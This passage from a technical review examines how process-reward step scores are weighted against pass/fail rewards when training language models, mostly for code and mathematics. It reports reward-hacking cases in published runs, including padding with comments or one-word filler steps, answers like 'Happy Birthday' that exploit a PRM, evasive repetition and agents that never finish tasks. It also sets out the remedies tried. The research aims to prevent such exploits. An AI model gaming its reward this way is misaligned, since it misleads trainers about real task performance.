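Normalisation also affects how much each problem contributes to training, even when the only reward is pass/fail. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) writes many policy-gradient methods in a common form that weights each problem's update according to its pass rate $p$. For GRPO the weight is the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as in Bay and Yearick's result. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight is $p(1-p)$.

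GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most weight to problems with a 50% pass rate, but Dr. GRPO's weight falls faster on either side. A problem with a 50% pass rate counts about twice as much as one with a pass rate of one in 16 under GRPO, and about four times as much under Dr. GRPO. It counts five times as much as a problem with a 1% pass rate under GRPO, and 25 times as much under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, therefore shifts effort towards problems that are very hard or nearly solved.

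When Decugis and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train on software repair tasks, the policy mostly became more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes, and made little progress on the hardest ones. They then multiplied the advantage by $1-p$, which moves the highest weight to problems with a pass rate $p$ of one third. On LiveCodeBench, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 37.4% to 40.3% and its pass@100 from 62.5% to 66.0%, although the run with the modified advantage also trained for longer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, both scores fell by 0.8 points. These comparisons show that the weighting of problems can matter, but they don't include standard GRPO, so they don't show whether its division by the standard deviation helps.

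The analysis assumes pass/fail rewards and doesn't extend to PRMs. If a trainer adds step scores and leaves out the division, the process part of an update has a typical size of $\lambda\sigma_P$ on every problem, while the outcome part shrinks with $\sigma_R$ as the pass rate falls. If the PRM's scores vary equally on all problems, step scores still make up a larger share of the update on harder problems, but those updates are small.

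## How do models exploit step scores, and what prevents it?

Models exploit step scores by producing more of whatever earns them, whether or not it helps the program work. In published training runs, models have padded programs with extra lines and comments, written meaningless reasoning steps, and kept gathering information until a session ran out of turns. The remedies that worked limit the total step score an attempt can earn, tie step scores to the test result, or phase them out during training. Much of the detailed evidence comes from mathematics rather than code.

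### When the score stops tracking the goal

A PRM's score is a proxy for the trainer's true goal, a working program. Early in training, raising the proxy often raises the pass rate too. Over-optimization is training that keeps raising the proxy while performance on the true goal stops improving or gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. The related term "reward hacking" usually refers to the behavior that produces the misleading scores, such as padding.

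Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect before reasoning models existed. They trained policies against a proxy reward model and scored them with a separate, fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. Larger policies gained less from this training but over-optimised by about the same amount. At a given distance from the starting point, a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach but did not measurably improve its gold score.

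A policy trained with step scores receives many scores per attempt, so it has more opportunities to exploit ones that are too high. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the most commonly reported forms of this exploitation, including reasoning that never reaches a solution, very few or very short steps, meaningless repetition, and correct answers reached through faulty logic.

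### Padding with lines, comments and filler

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai and colleagues describe how a policy can inflate its reward by writing extra lines that the PRM scores above zero. Suppose a failing program has 40 lines that each score 0.5. With λ = 0.25 and no correction for length, the step scores add up to

$$0.25 \times 40 \times 0.5 = 5$$

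which is five times the reward for passing every test. Dividing by the number of lines, as Dai and colleagues do, reduces this to 0.125.

The policy can still raise the average by adding lines that are easy to get right, especially comments. A comment can't break a program, so if the policy could complete the program before the comment, it normally can afterwards, and the prefix still gets a label of +1. If ten lines of code average 0.2, adding ten comments that score 1 raises the average to 0.6. This is why Dai and colleagues labeled comments 0 in the PRM's training data. If the PRM scores them 0, the same ten comments lower the average to 0.1.

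Giving comments a zero label doesn't completely remove the incentive to add them. If ten lines of code average −0.6, adding ten comments that score 0 raises the average to −0.3. At λ = 0.25 the gain is only 0.075, but it is available on the failing programs where the step scores count most. Leaving comments out of the line count would remove this gain. The published results don't test the zero label and the division by line count separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

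Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues (2024) documented padding in more detail on mathematics in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using a reward that combined the sum of a PRM's step scores with a reward for a correct answer. In one solution, the policy wrote five reasonable steps and then a long series of steps that each contained only a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. That solution received a total reward of 146, while a correct answer was worth 5.

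The PRM scored the filler steps shown between 0.12 and 0.20, well below the 0.93 or more it gave the real steps. But its scale ran from 0 to 1, so even a low-scoring step added to the total. A more accurate PRM would have solved this problem only if it scored filler at exactly zero.

Two common remedies also failed when Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues tested them on deliberately padded solutions. With a fixed penalty for every step, solutions full of nonsense or repeated steps could still earn far more than the original. Dividing the total score by length worked better, but it favored a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough, probably because copies of a high-scoring sentence raise the average, as comments do in code.

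### Changing how the scores add up

Several rules prevent a policy from collecting unlimited reward by adding steps. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed two. Their clip rule, which is unrelated to clipping in PPO, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $s_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so filler reduces the total. Their delta rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next one:

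$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the answer check already covers it. Adding up the rewards from step $k$ to the end cancels the later scores and leaves only $s_k$. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score from the current one instead of the reverse. A step therefore keeps credit for its own score, and the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

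Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed a third rule as part of a method called PURE. It treats a solution as only as good as its worst step, which is also how researchers often use PRMs to choose among finished solutions. If step $w$ has the lowest score out of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t,\dots,s_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

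The table applies all the rules to a four-step solution whose third step contains an error. The scores run from −1 to 1, and the clip threshold is 0.7. The last row shows what happens to the first step's return if the policy appends a filler step that scores 0.2.

| Step | Score | Return, plain sum | Return, clip | Return, delta | Return, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
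| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of filler on step 1 | | +0.2 | −0.5 | none | none |

With the plain sum, the first two steps have positive returns even though the solution fails. In PURE's experiments, steps like these were often general remarks about how to approach the problem. The policy learned to write more of them and never got to the calculation, where it could lose points.

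#### Results on mathematics

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues compared their rules on MATH. The runs with raw and normalised scores got worse as training went on, so the table gives accuracy at the stage shown.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus raw PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% |
| Plus normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% |
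| Plus normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% |
| Plus PRM scores with clip | 30.3% |
| Plus PRM scores with delta | 30.7% |
| Plus PRM scores with clip and delta | 31.4% |

Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, using raw scores lowered the model's performance by more than 19 points, while the best use of the PRM raised it by less than one. The rules therefore did much more to prevent harm than to make the PRM useful. The training setup included a KL penalty, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the collapse. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, only delayed it.

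In the PURE paper, Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed step scores, the runs collapsed at training step 25, whether or not correct answers were also rewarded. By training step 80, the average over five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the 39.5% the model scored before training. With the minimum rule and no answer checking, the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. It also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

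But the minimum rule only postponed the exploitation. Around step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had started answering problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The PRM processes a solution from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without taking into account that nothing followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

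They addressed this by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems. Training then remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of that improvement comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either kind of reward alone. The mixed reward also did best on average with two other base models, by two to three points. This is encouraging for code, because trainers can usually test every program, and an empty program fails the tests.

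Cheng and colleagues also found that the baseline can create an exploit. When they subtracted the average score per step of the other attempts, solutions with more steps received a larger deduction for the same total reward. The policy learned to write its whole solution as one step, which left no intermediate steps to score. They avoided this by computing the baseline per token, over a fixed maximum length.

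Checking answers doesn't catch every exploit either. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B and doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after the first long, repetitive solutions with correct answers appeared. They passed the answer checker, and the PRM didn't penalise the repetition. Giving no reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector barely helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. A program that passes its tests can likewise contain pages of redundant code or come after pages of redundant reasoning.

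### Counting step scores only when the tests agree

A gate is a rule that lets the process reward count only if a condition holds. ReCode scores the reasoning that precedes a program from 0 to 1 and counts that score only if the program passes all its tests. Fan and colleagues compared this hard gate with two looser rules in 500-step runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. One added the reasoning score to every program's reward. The other was a soft gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed.

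The hard gate gave the best results on LiveCodeBench, and plain addition gave the worst. With plain addition, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within the first 50 steps, while accuracy stagnated. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate as accuracy improved.

A score near 1.0 was itself a warning sign. On one task involving perfect squares, reasoning from the model trained with ReCode covered negative inputs and scored 0.22, while reasoning from the model trained without reasoning scores omitted them and scored 0.06. If sound reasoning can score as low as 0.22, an average near 1.0 more likely reflects a style that the reward model overrates than a sudden improvement in reasoning.

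Comparing expected rewards shows why the gate matters. Let $p$ be the share of programs that pass and $q$ the average reasoning score, which we assume for simplicity is the same for passing and failing programs. Ignoring the reward for correct formatting, the expected reward is $p + q$ if the pass reward and reasoning score are added, and $p(1+q)$ with the hard gate.

| Policy | Plain addition | Hard gate |
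|---|---|---|
| Passes 50%, reasoning scores 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Passes 10%, reasoning scores 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.195 |

Plain addition favors the policy that rarely solves the problem but sounds convincing. The soft gate can give a high reward to a program that fails only some of its tests. The brute-force program from the grid problem passed 84% of its tests but could never have passed them all, so well-presented reasoning about the wrong algorithm would earn up to 0.84.

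A hard gate still leaves room for exploitation. A policy that always passes and scores 0.5 for its reasoning has an expected reward of 1.5, and so does one that passes only 75% of the time but scores 1.0. A smaller weight on the reasoning score would reduce this risk. The comparison of gates is also limited because the runs were short and the reward model often misjudged reasoning. A more accurate reward model might need less protection.

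#### The opposite gate

*VeriGate* (May 2026) uses step scores only when every attempt in a group fails, which is when ReCode ignores them. In these groups, each step's advantage depends on the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end, normalised within the group. Groups with both correct and incorrect attempts use ordinary GRPO, and all-pass groups produce no update. All-fail groups are common. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they made up 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one epoch.

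The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, correct answers only | 24.8% |
| Step scores only, no gate | 21.7% |
| Step scores in all-fail groups only (VeriGate) | 27.8% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores in all-fail groups only | 26.7% |

With the gate, even the crude method of multiplying all the step scores together worked, although it had ruined the model without one. However, the ungated runs didn't check answers at all, so these rows show that dropping the answer check is harmful more than they show that a gate is better than a weighted sum. A separate experiment combined the two rewards on every problem, with several fixed weights for the correct answer, and results didn't consistently improve as that weight increased.

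About two thirds of VeriGate's three-point advantage over GRPO comes from one benchmark, AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 1.6 points. The abstract's figures of about 20% and 12% are larger because they are relative gains, and a few extra correct answers on a hard benchmark make a large relative difference.

The gate also opens where the PRM is least reliable. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but much less well on harder problem sets. Scoring the same solutions with a second PRM not used in training can reveal exploitation there. Solutions from the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the training PRM but only 0.03 under the second, which shows that the policy had exploited the training PRM. For VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. But the average reward for correct answers was almost the same for both policies,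 at 0.017 and 0.016, so VeriGate's higher score under the second PRM had not yet led to more solved problems.

VeriGate's normalisation removes any benefit from a trick that raises or stretches all the scores in a group equally, but not from one that raises some scores more than others. VeriGate also sums scores that are never negative, so a longer solution can still get a higher total, as in the padding experiments. The method has not been tested on code.

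### Phasing out the step scores

A weight that helps early in training can do harm later. Zhao and colleagues observed this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, which trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers over many turns. For every turn, a language model gave +1 for real progress, such as new relevant information or a useful edit, 0 for routine work and −1 for mistakes. One run kept the balance weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30 according to

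$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

where $u$ is the number of the update. The weight falls quickly at first, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

The table gives results on 81 tasks from six films that were not used in training. Fine Cut, the longest kind of task, involves arranging dialogue, music and transitions. A session counts as cut off if it reached its limit on turns or text.

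| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Sessions cut off | Tool calls per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more images and reasoned longer, which are sensible habits for an editor, but it left almost half the sessions unfinished. This may be partly because inspecting another clip could earn +1, while finishing the work could count as routine and earn 0. The WebShop agent that stopped buying products had a similar incentive.

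Reducing the weight to zero preserved most of the extra inspection. The agent viewed 130 images per session, compared with 84 after outcome-only training, and still usually finished its work. Nearly all of the improvement over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, and the two methods were about equal on the three shorter kinds of task.

The judge's ratings of the untrained agent suggest why Fine Cut was different. Its sessions mixed good and bad turns much more than the others did, with 17% of turns rated positive and 36% negative. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between those turns, so step scores had more to add. Even with the fixed weight, training with step scores led to higher Fine Cut scores than training with outcome rewards alone. A policy can therefore exploit step scores on some tasks and still benefit from them on others.

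Zhao and colleagues chose the period from update 20 to 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. A trainer without such a run would have to guess, or watch for the process reward rising while the outcome reward falls. The study trained each method only once, and repeating the evaluation four times doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Still, the increase in unfinished sessions from 0.3% to 44.1% is too large to be sampling noise. Kimi K2.5's developers likewise reduced its bonuses for delegating work to zero during training.

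### Should step scores count on failing or passing programs?

Dai and colleagues weight step scores at 0.25 on failing programs and 0.025 on passing ones, to limit over-optimisation once the policy has a solution. ReCode uses step scores only on passing programs, because Fan and colleagues consider the scores of failing programs noisy and easy to exploit. Both teams report better performance than when they train on test results alone.

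Under each of the rules, every passing program earns more than every failing one. The table shows the possible rewards, leaving out format rewards and KL penalties.

| Rule | Failing program | Passing program |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.975 to 1.025 |
| ReCode, hard gate | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| ReCode, plain addition | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

Models can still exploit step scores under this ordering. Plain addition also never ranks a failing program above a passing one, yet it produced the inflated scores in ReCode's experiment. Training raises the average reward over many attempts, so a policy that rarely passes can compensate by collecting process reward on its failures. Dai's rule limits this but doesn't prevent it. On a problem the policy never solves, raising the average line score from −0.5 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the reward, about as much as raising the pass rate from zero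 to 22%.

Neither team tested the other's rule, so any explanation for their opposite choices is an inference. The most plausible one is that their scores measure different things. Dai's PRM estimates whether the policy can still complete a program successfully. This adds almost nothing to the test result when a program passes, since every line led to success, but it can show where a failed program went wrong. ReCode's reward model gives one score to the whole of the reasoning, so it can't locate the mistake in a failed attempt. Among programs that pass, though, it can distinguish careful reasoning from lucky reasoning, which tests can't. On this view, each team gives step scores the most weight where they add the most to the test results.

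The choice of algorithm may matter too. Dai and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts at the same problem, so a process reward of at most 0.25 remains small next to the reward of 1 for passing. ReCode uses GRPO, in which the balance weight cancels when every program fails, so a slightly more convincing explanation of a wrong program could be reinforced as strongly as a correct solution. ReCode's gate prevents that, but when every program passes, a small difference in reasoning scores can still lead to a large update, although it at least favors one working program over another.

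*VeriGate* suggests that the kind of score matters more than the algorithm. It uses GRPO and relies on step scores only when every attempt fails, yet it outperformed outcome rewards alone. Like Dai's PRM, its reward model scores individual steps for correctness. But its evidence comes from mathematics, and it differs from ReCode in many other ways. A direct test would train the same code model with both kinds of score under both algorithms. Some runs would count the scores only on failing programs, and others only on passing programs.

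## Which balance weight works best, and does it carry over to other tasks?

The best balance weight differs between tasks and models. Two 2026 projects trained the same model several times with different weights (a sweep) and got their best results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. They combined the rewards in different ways, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. Neither project tested its models on programming. A published value is therefore mainly a starting point for a new sweep.

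### Mathematics, tool use and search

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 10,000 mathematics and tool-use problems. GPT-5-mini scored each subgoal of an attempt from 0 to 3 using a rubric for the skill involved, and the process reward was a weighted average of those scores. The total reward gave the process reward weight $w$ and the outcome reward weight $1-w$.

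The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, on the 2025 AIME contest, and on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools.

| Process weight | Process weight divided by outcome weight | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

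A weight of 0.3 was best on all three tests, and at 0.7 the model did worse on all three than before training. The weight mattered more than the rubrics. At a weight of 0.3, rubrics added 6.7 points on BFCL to the 44.6% the model reached with a judge that scored steps without them. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score by 15.2 points.

The peak on BFCL is suspiciously sharp. At 0.1, nine tenths of the weight was on the outcome, yet training barely improved the score. It is hard to see why going from 0.1 to 0.3 should add 18 points. The scores are averages over eight runs, but if those are repeated evaluations of one trained model, chance differences between training runs could explain part of the peak. The agreement between the three tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because they probably measure the same four trained models. The sweep didn't include a weight of zero,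 so it doesn't show how much the step scores added.

*OASES* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) uses PPO to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the same model tries to answer the question from what it has found so far. A program gives this answer an F1 score from 0 to 1, based on how many words it shares with the correct answer. The reward for the search is the change in that score multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the reward is $0.5\alpha$.

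On the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with $\alpha = 0.6$ and a 14-billion-parameter model with $\alpha = 0.2$. Every positive weight did better than zero. In a separate comparison with the smaller model, the default weight of 0.5 raised F1 on this dataset only from 58.6 to 59.7. Because the gains are so small, the best weight could easily change in a second training run.

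The agents probably tolerated a wide range of weights because of what the process reward measured. Let $\gamma_t$ be the score of the answer after search $t$, and $R$ the score of the final answer. Over an attempt with $T$ searches, the changes add up, so the total reward is

$$R + \alpha\,(\gamma_T - \gamma_0)$$

The score $\gamma_T$ comes from an answer based on everything the agent found, so it should usually be close to $R$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore mostly gives the agent more reward for the same goal. In *SCRIBE*, by contrast, the judge can give a high score to an attempt that ends in a wrong answer, so a large weight can train the policy away from correct answers.

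### Why the best values are not comparable

The table adds Wang's experiment on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where an agent earned step rewards for predicting what it would observe next.

| Sweep | Task | Model size | Total reward | Values tried | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ferraro | Mathematics and tool use | 4 billion | $(1-w)$ × outcome + $w$ × average step score | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3 |
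| Zhang and colleagues | Search | 7 billion | Outcome + $\alpha$ × changes in answer score | 0 and several positive values | 0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Search | 14 billion | Outcome + $\alpha$ × changes in answer score | 0 and several positive values | 0.2 |
| Wang | Household tasks | 4 billion | Outcome + $\lambda$ × changes in prediction accuracy | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | None; training collapsed at all three |

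The weights in *SCRIBE* and *OASES* can be compared directly because GRPO's normalisation removes any factor common to both rewards, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. *SCRIBE* worked best with a weight of 0.3 on the process reward and 0.7 on the outcome reward, a ratio of 0.43. The nearest ratios it tested were 0.11 and 1, so the best ratio could lie anywhere between them. That range includes both of the best values from *OASES*, so the two projects don't clearly disagree.

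Reward scales also differ, which makes the weights harder to compare. The judge in *SCRIBE* gives up to 3 points. If training uses those points directly, with a weight of 0.3 on the process reward and 0.7 on an outcome reward of 0 or 1, the weighted process reward can vary by 0.9 and the weighted outcome reward by 0.7. If training first divides the points by 3, the weighted process reward can vary by only 0.3. Wang's agent earned 10 points for completing a task, whereas the outcome reward in *OASES* is at most 1, so equal weights would have different effects in those two projects.

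*SCRIBE* averages the quality of the steps over an attempt, while *OASES* adds up improvements. An agent that already has good information can therefore keep a high reward under *SCRIBE* without making progress, but it can't keep earning reward under *OASES*. Comparing the sweeps properly would require the effective weight, which also depends on how much each reward varied among attempts at the same problem.

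Weights used for code differ even more. Dai and colleagues used weights as low as 0.025, while ReCode gave its gated reasoning score a weight of 1. The two projects use different formulas, so neither weight would make sense in the other's.

### Weights that change during training

A weight that is best on average over a training run may be too low at the start and too high at the end. The agent that edited movie trailers did better when the weight on its step scores faded to zero than when it stayed fixed. Other projects have changed the balance between other kinds of reward.

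In *ToolRL*, Cheng Qian and colleagues trained models to call tools using two schedules that shifted emphasis from format, which is easy to learn, towards correctness. One switched abruptly after 30 steps, and the other changed the balance a little at every step. The table shows the ratio of the format reward's range to the correctness reward's range, followed by accuracy on BFCL.

| Schedule | Format range divided by correctness range | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
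|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/6 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Abrupt | 1/2, then 1/12 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual | 1, falling to 1/3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

The gradual schedule beat fixed weights for two of the three models, by 0.8 and 2.8 points, and the abrupt one did worse for all three. Cheng Qian and colleagues conclude that sudden changes disrupt learning. They may be right, but the schedules also covered different ranges. The gradual one never reduced the format reward to less than a third of the correctness reward, while the abrupt one cut it to a twelfth. To isolate the effect of suddenness, both schedules would have to start and finish at the same weights.

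In *JudgePanel*, Yiyue Qian and colleagues used a rule that adjusts the weights automatically. Their model evaluates answers by writing out a panel discussion. Four rewards score its verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether discussing was worthwhile, and the format. Every five steps, the rule compares the average of each reward, $\bar R_k$, with a preset target $\rho_k$ and updates its weight $w_k$:

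$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,\big[1 + a\,(\rho_k - \bar R_k)\big], \qquad w_k \leftarrow 0.3\,w_k + 0.7\,\tilde w_k$$

The rate $a$ is 0.5 for a reward below its target and 0.1 for one above it. Suppose the verdict reward has a weight of 5, a target of 0.95 and an average of 0.75. Then $\tilde w_k$ is 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. If the format reward has a weight of 2, a target of 0.99 and a perfect average of 1, its weight falls by less than 0.002. The rule therefore shifts the balance almost entirely by raising the weights of rewards that are below their targets.

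Adjusting the weights during training raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, another test of judges, compared with fixed weights. But a better fixed setting might have done as well. If the verdict reward stays 0.2 below its target, its weight nears the upper limit of 10 after about ten updates. The weight on the discussion reward can also rise, from 2 to its limit of 4. Both weights have then doubled while the format weight has stayed near 2, which has the same effect as halving the format weight.

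The rule also still needs tuning. It has 16 settings: a starting weight and a target for each reward, two rates, a smoothing factor, an update interval and two pairs of limits. For a PRM, it could move the weight in the wrong direction. Low step scores would raise the weight, and scores are likely to be low on hard problems, where step labels tend to be least reliable.

### What carries over: the scorer, the rule or the number?

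On a new task, a method's reward model may still give useful scores, its rule for combining process and outcome rewards may still work, and its balance weight may still be the best one. Success in one of these respects is weak evidence of success in the others.

The best evidence for code concerns the reward model and the gate. Fan and colleagues trained their reward model on reasoning about programs, then used it with the same gate to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 51.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for training on correct answers alone. The two methods tied on MATH500. The gain came from Minerva Math, where accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.2%, and from the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 10 of 30 problems rather than eight.

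Mathematics may have been an easy case, because the reward model chose the better of two finished solutions in 99.8% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, compared with 88.6% of its code pairs. The reward model and gate also worked on code with a different policy, Qwen3-4B. All these runs gave the reasoning score a weight of 1, which worked in each case, but another value might have worked better.

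In DM-PRM, using the same decision model as the scorer helped on both ALFWorld and WebShop, but Jiajun Fan and colleagues changed the baseline and lowered the weight for WebShop. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear whether the lower weight was necessary.

Jiang and Ferraro also reused their weight of 0.3 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 40.8% to 63.4%, while step scores without rubrics reached 48.3%. A reused weight can therefore work well, but without a second sweep we can't tell how far it is from the best weight for this model.

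#### The same checks on ten data-science tasks

A process reward may predict success on one task and not on another. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov et al., 2026) measured this for agents that write Python to analyse tables and build predictive models. The ten tasks included predicting which bank customers would leave and how many people would visit a place. Hidden checks scored the agent's planning and code, for example whether it handled missing values and kept test data out of training. A third part of the reward measured how well the agent's model predicted validation data.

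The default reward gave these parts weights of 0.15 for planning, 0.30 for code and 0.55 for prediction. Tsymbalov and colleagues recalculated the reward for the same 3,360 attempts using other weights. They then measured the rank correlation, within each task, between the reward during the attempt and the quality of the final model on hidden test data. A correlation of 1 means the attempts fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relationship.

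| Parts of the reward included | Average correlation | Range over ten tasks | Tasks with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.65 | 9 |
| All three, default weights | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.59 | 9 |
| Planning and code, equal weights | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.41 | 6 |
| Code only | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.40 | 6 |

The prediction score is an early measure of the outcome, so the last two rows are closest to a pure process reward. Following good practice moderately predicted a good final model on one task, but did not predict it at all on several others. A λ tuned on a task like the first would probably be too high for the others, because it would reward steps that don't affect the result.

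Tsymbalov and colleagues didn't train any models, so they didn't test λ. They instead prompted agents to maximise the process reward, which selects for reward much less strongly than training does. With two versions of the prompt, the reward rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while final quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039 on a scale where a strong reference model scores 1.

### Why a good value might fail elsewhere

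A simple statistical model helps explain what the best λ depends on. Suppose the outcome reward and the PRM both estimate how good a step is, in the same units. Each has independent random errors, with variances $v_O$ and $v_P$ for a single attempt, and the PRM also has a systematic error $b$ that it repeats every time. If $n$ attempts contain the step, the random errors partly average out but the systematic one doesn't. The combination with the smallest expected squared error uses

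$$\lambda^* = \frac{v_O}{v_P + n\,b^2}$$

With $v_O = v_P = 1$ and $b^2 = 0.05$, the best λ is 0.71 for 8 attempts and 0.24 for 64. The formula leaves out that the policy also learns to exploit the PRM's errors during real training, but it shows why the best λ can depend on the size of the training run as well as on the task.

**Attempt length.** In a longer attempt, more steps affect the result, so the outcome is a noisier measure of any one step. That raises $v_O$ and favors a higher λ. Dai and colleagues found that their PRM helped on longer responses but not on short ones, which fits this prediction. But they used the same weights for all lengths and didn't look for the best λ at each.

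*OASES* partly tests how the accuracy of the evaluator that gives process rewards affects training. The evaluator normally trains together with the search agent. Erhan Zhang and colleagues tried five replacements: the agent's own model without evaluator training, and four frozen models, including GPT-4o. Across three datasets, 12 of the 15 results were worse than a baseline with neither process rewards nor evaluator training. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent reached an F1 of 60.6 with the trained evaluator, 57.4 with GPT-4o and 58.4 in the baseline. The choice of evaluator can therefore determine whether the same method helps or harms, and a larger evaluator isn't necessarily better. A lower weight on the process rewards might have limited the damage, but they didn't test one.

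**Pass rate.** With joint normalisation in GRPO, a fixed λ has more influence on problems that few programs solve, but it cancels out when every program fails. Wang's experiment confirmed the cancellation. The sweeps in *SCRIBE* and *OASES* didn't separate problems by pass rate, so they don't show how the best λ changes with pass rate when some programs succeed.

**Model size.** Only *OASES* swept the weight at two model sizes, using one dataset. The best weight was lower for the larger model, even though a larger model should also be a better evaluator, which would favor a higher weight. The larger model may have learned more from final answers alone, or the difference may be chance. Either way, using a λ tuned on a small model to train a large one is risky.

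### Choosing a weight for a new coding task

The following procedure is an inference from these results, and no one has tested it as a whole. It assumes GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a PRM that scores lines or turns.

1. Sample 16 programs for each of a few hundred problems before training, run the tests and score every step. Record the pass rate, the share of all-fail groups, the number of steps per program, and the average spread of each reward within groups that contain both passes and failures.

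2. Check how often the PRM scores a passing program above a failing one for the same problem, and do this separately for easy and hard problems. A pooled figure can be very misleading. Suppose a PRM gives every program for an easy problem 0.8 and every program for a hard one 0.2. If 90% of the easy programs pass and 10% of the hard ones do, the PRM ranks a random pass above a random failure about 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within each problem it does no better than a coin toss. If the PRM is close to chance within problems, improving it is more useful than tuning λ.

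3. Test whether the PRM can find mistakes as well as rank programs. Break one line in each of a hundred working programs, confirm that the tests now fail, and see whether the score drops at that line.

4. Choose a normalisation that keeps λ effective in all-fail groups, such as subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise the sweep will leave the step scores at full strength on the hardest problems.

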